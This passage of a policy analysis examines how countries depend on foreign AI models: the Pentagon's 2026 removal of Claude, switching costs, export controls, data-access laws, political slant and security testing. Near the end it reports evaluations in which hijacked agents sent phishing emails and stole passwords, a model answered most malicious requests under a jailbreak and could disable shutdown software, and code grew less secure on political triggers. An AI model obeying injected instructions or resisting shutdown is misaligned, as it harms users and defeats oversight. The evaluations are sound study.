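Pressure can work better before a system is in place, as in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, amid what Sharma describes as American pressure. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Malaysia also needs American chips for its growing data-centre industry, so it had a strong reason not to risk breaking those rules.

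Nobody cut off a model in that case, and Malaysians could still download DeepSeek just as easily afterwards. The dispute was mainly about the hardware. But it is the clearest example so far of a government changing its AI plans under foreign pressure, in this case from the United States over a Chinese product.

### The next release

Sharma warns that even users with their own copy of a model depend on the maker for the next version. If the maker withholds it, their current copy will still work, so they will notice the loss only gradually.

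How much this matters depends on the task. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model during five upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (margin of error −1.9 to +0.2), although the new models usually scored at least five points higher on the coding test. Missing one upgrade would probably make little difference to an ordinary software team.

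The gap between models is much larger in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, of 41 known flaws in web browser software, Kimi never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Still, a country that had to rely on open models would have weaker tools for finding its own flaws than a country with the newest closed ones.

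Governments already get new closed models at different times. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, and it still had no access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, at that point, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's AI Security Institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release either, although it had tested a new OpenAI model.

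China could also restrict exports of its open models. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the Chinese public. Compliance Week observed that Beijing would need to add little to those rules to control which models leave the country.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.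 The ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Washington's order in June stopped people from using a hosted model that was already running, whereas Beijing's draft leaves hosted use alone. The draft also exempts open weights that people already have, so Singapore could keep using the Qwen model behind SEA-LION. It could affect the next Qwen, if the government decided that the model was too capable to publish or approved it only after a long delay. Users would find out only when the release failed to appear. The simplified process for open-source exports suggests that Beijing does not want to stop such releases in general, but the final rules will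 matter more than the draft.

### Which of the five links hold

None of these cases shows all five links of the claimed trap.

| Case | Cheap offer to create reliance | Hard to leave | Trigger | Demand on the user | User gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | No | Mythos more than Fable | Amazon's report | None known | Nothing to accept |
| Limits on Chinese users, 2024–25 | No | No | Company policy | None | Nothing to accept |
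| Criminal Court officials, 2025 | No | Partly | Cases against Israeli leaders | Drop the cases | Not by December 2025 |
| Malaysia, 2025 | No | American chips, yes | Plan to use Huawei chips | Avoid Huawei chips | Announcement withdrawn |

The power to cut off access is the best-documented part of the argument that foreign models create dependency. The United States can stop foreigners from using a hosted model in an afternoon, by letter, without first publishing its grounds. It is much less certain that users cannot switch, because most Fable users moved to an older Claude model and carried on. They would have had more trouble if the order had covered every Claude model, or every American one.

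The June order was also poorly suited to coercion because it took the models away from Americans too, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. A more selective system would be easier to use against one country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading AI companies have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced models. If companies also learn to check nationality reliably, Washington could cut off a single country with little harm to itself, which would make a threat to do so more believable.

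The history of GPS suggests how other countries might react. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, and Russia and China also have their own.

The June order affected allies of the United States more than it affected China. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the order mostly took Fable 5 from people in countries friendly to the United States, along with Americans. It may also have shut out some Chinese developers who used intermediaries, which could have been part of its purpose. Britain got no exemption despite being an ally, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back before European ones.

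The Chinese government is not known to have cut foreigners off from an AI model, partly because so many of them run downloaded copies that it could not disable.

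## What it costs to replace a model

When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, most of its users moved to an older Claude model in the same tool and had almost nothing to rebuild. Moving to another company's model takes more work, and how much more depends on what the user has built around the old one.

### What has to be redone

Replacing a model usually starts with the prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a task. Prompts are text, so users can keep them when they switch, but developers have often adjusted the wording for weeks to suit one model. Another model may follow the same prompt too literally or give answers twice as long.

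Many models also use other software. A tax office's model might look up a taxpayer's record by writing a request in a fixed format, which the office's software carries out. Translating between different makers' formats is a small programming job, but checking that the new model requests the right record at the right time takes longer.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of one model, so it does not transfer to another. The user keeps the training examples but has to pay to train the next model on them.

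The user needs tests to check whether the new model is good enough, such as the questions and ideal answers that the British government keeps for GOV.UK Chat. A user without tests has to write them before switching or discover the mistakes afterwards. The same tests work on any model, so they also make later changes cheaper. An organisation with sensitive data may also have to repeat its security approval.

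Staff also have to unlearn old habits. People who have used a model for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers to check twice. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* warns that staff will keep looking for the old model's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine she worried they might trust the new model too much at first.

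Security approval takes about as much work whether a model has one use or fifty. But prompts, connections, tests and habits build up with every new task, so they cost more to replace the longer an organisation uses a model.

Small differences between models matter more for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. Suppose the old model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the new one 97 percent. Someone asking single questions would barely notice. On a 20-step task where every step has to be right, the old model succeeds about 82 percent of the time and the new one about 54 percent. A team switching models would have to redesign the task or add checks.

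### How Claude spread through the Pentagon

The best-documented forced replacement so far is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. At the start of that year, Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. An official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) said this was partly because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Anthropic had also done more than its rivals to send engineers to work with military users.

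Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the American software company Palantir. Claude mainly sorted and summarised intelligence reports, and it could not fire a weapon.

In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the model might refuse a request during the next battle. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), he described a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders saw how much they depended on one supplier.

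Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes". It threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to obtain an unrestricted version. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

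On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The formal supply-chain designation followed in early March. A 6 March memo gave commanders and contractors 180 days to comply. It allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative" (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

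### The forecasts and what happened

Just before the order, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military could need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace everything Claude did. Operators would have to change how they fed data to the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and confirm that the replacement worked as expected.

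Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, saying in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. Both accounts can be true because certification and reconnection were most of the work.

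The Pentagon began testing rival models three days after the designation, asking 25 heavy users which they preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the tools used in operations in Iran.

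Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, though some were still settling the details. Newer suppliers said the military now took less than three months to bring them onto secret networks, down from 18 months or longer, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. This faster process probably explains why the longest forecast was wrong. The Pentagon controlled the slowest step and could speed it up, which a bank with an outside regulator could not do.

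On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say what the percentage measured, and, as the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, he had reason to present the move as a success.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to an article on the South Korean news site iNews24 (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). That was just over seven months after Trump's order and more than a month after the original target of late August. The BBC's sources blamed the delay on the number of systems that contained Claude.

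Accounts of Maven's move away from Claude are hard to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC, as 정 summarises it, lists Maven among the places where Claude ran and does not exclude it from the delay. Both could be right if other systems held up the move. Some users left Maven's version of Claude early. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the service would not use it, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But Reuters' sources said that month that developers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The public cannot check when that work ended.

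The seven months included deliberate delay as well as technical work, because some staff were still using Claude or expected a settlement. Court rulings encouraged both hope and doubt. In late August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic illegal. An appeals court then upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

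The Pentagon also had to find out where it was using Claude. In February it reportedly asked its commands how much they relied on Anthropic, and in March it told contractors to do the same check.

### Whether the replacements were worse

In March, staff complained to Reuters that they were losing a better tool. One official said people were using Microsoft Excel for some data searches that Claude used to do. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data, and a contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Sources also told Axios that Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, 2026).

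By September Michael was saying the opposite, that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. But they were comparing new releases with the Claude they had used before the ban, and might have liked a newer Claude too.

An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with it as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. Those limits would have slowed work with any model, so the difference is weak evidence against the replacements.

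Replacing Claude on GenAI.mil also took longer than one defence official had forecast. In February the official expected more leading models there before summer. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

In May the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. Mythos is unusually strong at hacking, and the agency may have wanted it because no rival could match it. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment". Even a government determined to drop a model's maker may make an exception when the model is clearly ahead at an important task.

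### How far the case applies to foreign models

The Pentagon had advantages that a foreign customer might lack. Anthropic is American, so the two sides could take their dispute to American courts. The Pentagon chose to leave and set its own timetable, and it kept using Claude in the war on Iran while it prepared replacements. Three other American companies already had contracts of the same size as Anthropic's, although none of their models was as well established on classified networks.

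The Pentagon's most important advantage was that it could keep using Claude while it moved to new models. This spared it most of the harm from waiting, which made up $36 million of the $44.4 million total for the imaginary tax agency without a fallback. If a foreign government had cut off Claude on 27 February, the users who depended on it most would have spent months without an equivalent. In June, users of Fable 5 had only hours of warning.

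But replacing a model was unusually hard for the Pentagon, which had to recertify software for secret networks during a war while some of its own staff resisted. A town council that uses a model to draft letters could replace it with far less work.

Michael concluded that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and he now wants several suppliers on the same terms. All the leading commercial models he named are American. That suits the Pentagon, but Britain or India would be exposed to an order from Washington if they relied on the same models.

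### What ordinary users face

Trump's order also covered civilian agencies, whose experience is closer to that of an ordinary office. The Treasury said that about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and that the switch had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. They moved to tools from OpenAI and Google and were trying out Grok. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, had only begun to introduce Claude and expected no effect on its work. NASA was testing one Claude chatbot and planning another, and it was unclear whether either had a ready alternative.

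The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, and it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days of the order. But GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). Employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them to something else.

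Agencies' own records did not always show where they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to review possible cyberattacks, but through another company's product, which accessed the model on Amazon's cloud.

Large companies also say they avoid depending on one model. Fortune (2026) reports that the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on a single supplier. Such statements are weak evidence because companies and agencies have reason to sound unworried, and these gave no figures for hours or money. The figures from the June suspension are better evidence, but Hua's developers stayed with the same maker and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch.

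The quality gap between the leading models and the next best is now fairly small for many purposes. Sharma notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is within one generation of the best American models on independent measures. Chinese models are also cheaper.

Whether a lower price is enough to make a customer switch models depends on how much the customer has built on its current one. Suppose a company would save $5,000 a month with a cheaper model, and an engineer costing $1,000 a day needs three days to move and test each automated task. With four tasks, the move costs $12,000 and pays for itself in under three months. With 40 tasks, it costs $120,000 and takes two years to pay for itself, by which time there will be better and cheaper models. AI coding tools can now do much of the rewriting, which shortens the payback period, but people still have to check the results.

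A supplier therefore has reason to charge little at the start. Several companies, including Anthropic, offered their AI to US federal agencies for $1 a year each, though many of these discounts were temporary. An agency that accepted would have paid almost nothing at first but might still have needed months of staff time to replace the model later. American companies made these offers to their own government, which suggests that low opening prices are an ordinary way to win customers.

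### The chips, cloud, training and loans around the model

The Pentagon changed models but kept Palantir and Amazon. While it was removing Claude, it was also using Maven for more of its work. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Nobody tried to replace Maven, so there is no figure for what that would cost. A replacement would have to do everything those older systems did as well as answer questions.

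Sharma's warning about Chinese suppliers rests on the claim that a model is easy to change but the things sold with it are not. In August 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model in a data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. Huawei opened cloud data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with them, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan.

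*AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) describes how such a package can make it hard for a customer to switch suppliers. A government that already has a Chinese phone network finds it simpler to buy cloud services that work well with it, and then applications that run on that cloud, so each purchase encourages the next from the same source. Leaving then means replacing several connected parts at once. State banks help pay for the package. Huawei had installed about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks by 2021, which gave it a large base to build on.

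Some of these parts are harder to replace than others. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes "days, not years". But a government that has built a data centre around Huawei chips has to buy new hardware to switch to American ones. Moving between clouds means transferring data and rebuilding the applications that use it. Training programmes probably create the least dependence, since engineers who learned on Qwen already know most of what they need to work with another model, and American firms run similar programmes.

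Of a country's ties to a foreign supplier, a loan lasts longest. Ethiopia brought in Ericsson to escape ZTE's demands but still owes Huawei money until 2030. If a Chinese bank lends a government money for an AI data centre, the government will still owe the debt even if it later deletes every Chinese model.

American companies sell bundles too. Amazon's position in the Pentagon's cloud helped Claude become the military's main model. Sharma notes that African projects to build national AI rely heavily on American clouds and grants, and that Nvidia sells governments "sovereign AI" packages that leave them dependent on Nvidia. She adds that Washington's own programmes to export AI are still mostly plans.

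The evidence that bundles raise the cost of leaving is mostly about design and incentives. Few countries have owned an AI bundle for long, so there is no record of a government trying to leave one and failing. Malaysia withdrew its plan for DeepSeek on Huawei chips within a day, before it had much to remove. Thibaut finds that customers are becoming more wary because of hidden loan terms, fears of surveillance and a better understanding of long-term dependence. Sharma's warning is therefore most useful to governments that have not yet signed and can still buy the model, the data centre and the loan separately.

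Removing only a model is much quicker than removing telecom equipment. In December 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The table compares the removal of Claude, which was far more deeply embedded than DeepSeek's models, with two removals of Huawei equipment.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Huawei and ZTE in small American networks | Huawei in British 5G |
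|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Six months | Until May 2026, with many extensions | About seven and a half years |
| Progress | Finished in just over seven months | 42% of projects complete in June 2026, more than five years after the first funding | Deadline at the end of 2027 |
| Cost | No public total | $4.98 billion approved | Up to £2 billion, estimated in 2020 |
| Physical work | Almost none; software, testing, approval and retraining | Crews replace equipment at each site | Crews replace equipment at each site |
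| Who pays | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic loses the sales | The US government | Phone companies |

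## Influence without a cut-off: data, slanted answers and hidden faults

Being able to replace a model quickly protects a user against losing it, but does much less against a supplier or government that benefits while the model works normally. The host could read what users type, the model could favour its home government's views, or the software it writes could contain security flaws. The supplier doesn't have to threaten or ask for anything, and the user may be free to leave at any time. Researchers have measured slanted answers in some detail, but there is far less public evidence about what governments do with the data or whether anyone has planted a fault on purpose.

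### What the host of a model can see

Encryption protects a question as it travels over the internet, but the host's machines normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. Whoever runs those machines can therefore read the question, any attached documents and the answer. A trade ministry's questions could reveal its negotiating position. If a customer uses the model through a cloud company, that company's machines handle the text, and whether the model's maker also sees it depends on the contracts.

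Suppliers already examine some of this material. DeepSeek's terms let it review users' behaviour to comply with the law and build databases for recognising illegal content, according to nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*. American companies also watch for misuse.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. American courts can therefore order the release of a customer's questions stored in a Frankfurt data centre if an American company runs it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

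Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has separately let intelligence agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules but not each target.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for an investigation. American companies can challenge a government demand for data in independent courts, which Chinese companies cannot realistically do. But a foreign customer of an American company may never learn of a demand, and has weaker legal protection than an American.

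These laws show what each government can demand. Because of secrecy on both sides, outsiders cannot tell how often either government demands a foreign customer's conversations with a model, so they cannot compare how the two use their powers in practice.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need an outside host. The weights do not send anything back to their maker, so Alibaba cannot see what a ministry asks its own copy of Qwen unless other software connected to the model sends the data out. If the ministry runs that copy on Amazon's cloud, Amazon handles the text and American law applies, so the ministry's data would be more exposed to the American government than to the Chinese government, even though the model is Chinese.

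### Refusals and slanted answers

China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could incite subversion or separatism. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The most direct test of the effect is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), which asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered topics that Chinese censors had suppressed, along with milder ones. In Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

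Some answers were false. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American range, so refusal was the more consistent difference between the Chinese and American models.

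The study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap, but the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker. Some of the models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

The slant of a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, varied with the language of the question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the model in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with only 7 percent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A Peruvian ministry using the model in Spanish would encounter little of this slant. Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question.

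American models also avoid offending some governments. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the ten models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where those countries' laws do not apply.

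Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and wrote all five criticising Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material (Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). The board used a small set of prompts and says it cannot tell whether the pattern comes from training data, company policy or something else.

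One possible cause is that Chinese state media gets into American companies' training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on little or none of this material and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. Osmonbekov reports that nearly 80 percent of the time, the retrained model's answer was more favorable to Beijing than the original's.

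The researchers could not retrain the closed American models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. These models are old, but Messing, a co-author, found that current ones reproduce phrases from state media more often than the models in the study did. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias* (2025) also found that all 11 models it tested, wherever their makers were based, moved towards pro-China positions when asked in Mandarin.

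Beijing can therefore influence the answers of a model that it did not supply and cannot switch off. None of this research shows that it set out to influence American models, since its domestic propaganda is a large part of published Chinese text.

A model's slant can also affect many subjects besides China. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages and then rate how positive each description was. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. A government in Riyadh or Jakarta might well consider these slants a foreign influence too.

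On general cultural questions, Chinese models may even lean towards the United States. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with survey measures of American and Chinese culture. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 stayed closer to the United States even when the researchers asked in Chinese or told them to answer as a Chinese person would. The only model that came close to China was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked in Chinese.

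### Whether retraining removes the slant

Developers who adapt an open-weight model can retrain it, but this often leaves much of the slant in place. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and foreign models built on them, and found none completely free of official Chinese narratives. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built one of the models on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked this model in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials, and once said it was inclined to support Beijing's position.

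NurAI, a Malaysian model built on DeepSeek for Muslim users, gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history. When researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A model backed by the Singaporean government and built on Qwen3 repeated propaganda in some languages but not in others.

These developers wanted better Japanese or advice on Islamic law, so they had little reason to retrain the model on Xinjiang. Some other developers did try to remove the censorship, and Colville and colleagues found that none removed it entirely. Complete removal is a demanding standard, and the study asked each question only about three times and did not measure how much retraining helped. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence, funded the study. The Llama experiment suggests that a modest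 amount of training can shift a model's political answers, so a developer who knew which topics to cover could probably reduce the slant considerably.

Having the weights does not by itself remove political slant. The downloaded version of Kimi K2 Thinking closely followed the Chinese government's line on Taiwan, Xinjiang and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's website, which could search the internet, was more balanced on some of these subjects, but it stopped partway through other answers and refused to continue. A government worried about both data and slant may therefore have to choose between sending its questions to Moonshot and running a copy that gives more slanted answers on some political subjects.

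Local developers can also add their own restrictions. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen described reports of Emirati abuses in Yemen as fact in English and as unreliable in Arabic. The foreign suppliers were not responsible for these answers.

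### Whether the answers change people's minds

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 400 people talked to a model that the researchers presented as either American or Chinese. Participants' average attitude moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on the study's scale, a moderate change. The model's stated nationality did not affect this change, although people had slightly more human-like trust in the "American" model.

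The experiment shows that a conversation can shift opinion and that labelling a model as Chinese does not prevent this. But it measured attitudes straight after the conversation, and it tested the label rather than the slant of a Chinese model in ordinary use. It does not show that people who use Qwen for homework or tax questions come to think better of Beijing. Slanted answers are well documented, but their effect on a country's public opinion is still mostly a prediction.

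### Weak defences and flawed code

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

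These results are a good reason not to give that model access to passwords or email. They show that its defences against outsiders are weak, but they don't show that DeepSeek built in a way to attack its users.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", an argument that applies equally to a foreigner relying on an American model. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, however, it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the leading American models in capability (NIST). A Chinese safety group found in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but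 could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 customer descriptions that had no bearing on the task, and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. With no description, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

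CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50 percent, but the share of flawed programs rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43 percent. With 250 responses per description, that is about 20 more flawed programs. Across 121 descriptions, a few differences of that size could appear by chance. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because significant increases appeared for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human expert 91 percent of the time in a check of 85 responses.

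CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain words with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike tested the raw downloaded model, so running R1 locally would not avoid the problem. A smaller model based on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers often showed a stronger effect, so a flaw can pass from a Chinese model to one that started with American weights.

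Nobody can rule out deliberately planted behaviour by testing alone. Testers can try only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and researchers cannot yet read the weights well enough to be sure how it will behave in the rest. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The fear is reasonable, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted such behaviour, and CAISI and CrowdStrike have not reported any in their published findings. The same uncertainty applies to American models. Customers cannot examine the weights of a closed model, and the host can change it without their knowledge.

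### Influence through wide adoption

Lu and Winter-Levy argue that a supplier whose AI becomes common abroad gains some influence over other countries' rules on privacy, data security and model safety, and can see more of how others are developing AI. They also expect models to affect how people understand the world, more through subtle design choices than through open propaganda. They present this influence as a danger when the models are Chinese and an opportunity when they are American.

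The House Homeland Security Committee offers some of the best evidence that Beijing wants this influence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is closer to a documented plan behind a cheap offer than anything in the public record on Hambantota or Huawei. But many governments want influence, and the phrase about binding customers comes from researchers, not from an official order.

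Users can resist this influence by adapting models and using several. CEPA's Enrique Dans, who warns about dependence on Chinese technology, also thinks the best outcome is for Chinese competition to break up American oligopolies and give other countries more choice. Distrust limits influence too. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million and that several governments have banned it.

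But distrust of a brand protects only people who know they are using it. Developers continue to build on Chinese open-weight models, and their customers may not know. Many of the licences do not require a company to name the original model. Colville and colleagues add that under the European Union's AI Act, a company could use a renamed version of DeepSeek in a sensitive public service without DeepSeek being identified as its origin.

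### What a fallback model would cure

A fallback limits the damage from a cut-off because the user notices the loss immediately. With slanted answers or flawed code, the harm starts when the user adopts the model and grows until someone notices. Suppose a government's programmers use a model to write 1,000 programs a month, and the share with serious flaws rises from 19 to 27.2 percent. After a year they have 984 more programs with serious flaws. Switching to the fallback keeps them from adding to that number, but someone still has to find and repair those 984.

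| Harm | Would a fallback from another country help? |
|---|---|
| Host's government reads future questions | Partly; the new host's government might read them instead, while a local copy avoids both |
| Host already has past questions | No |
| Model refuses to answer | Yes, if the second model does answer |
| Model gives a slanted answer | Yes, but only if someone notices, for example by comparing the two |
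| Most models slant the same way in Chinese | Probably not |
| Flawed code is already in use | No |
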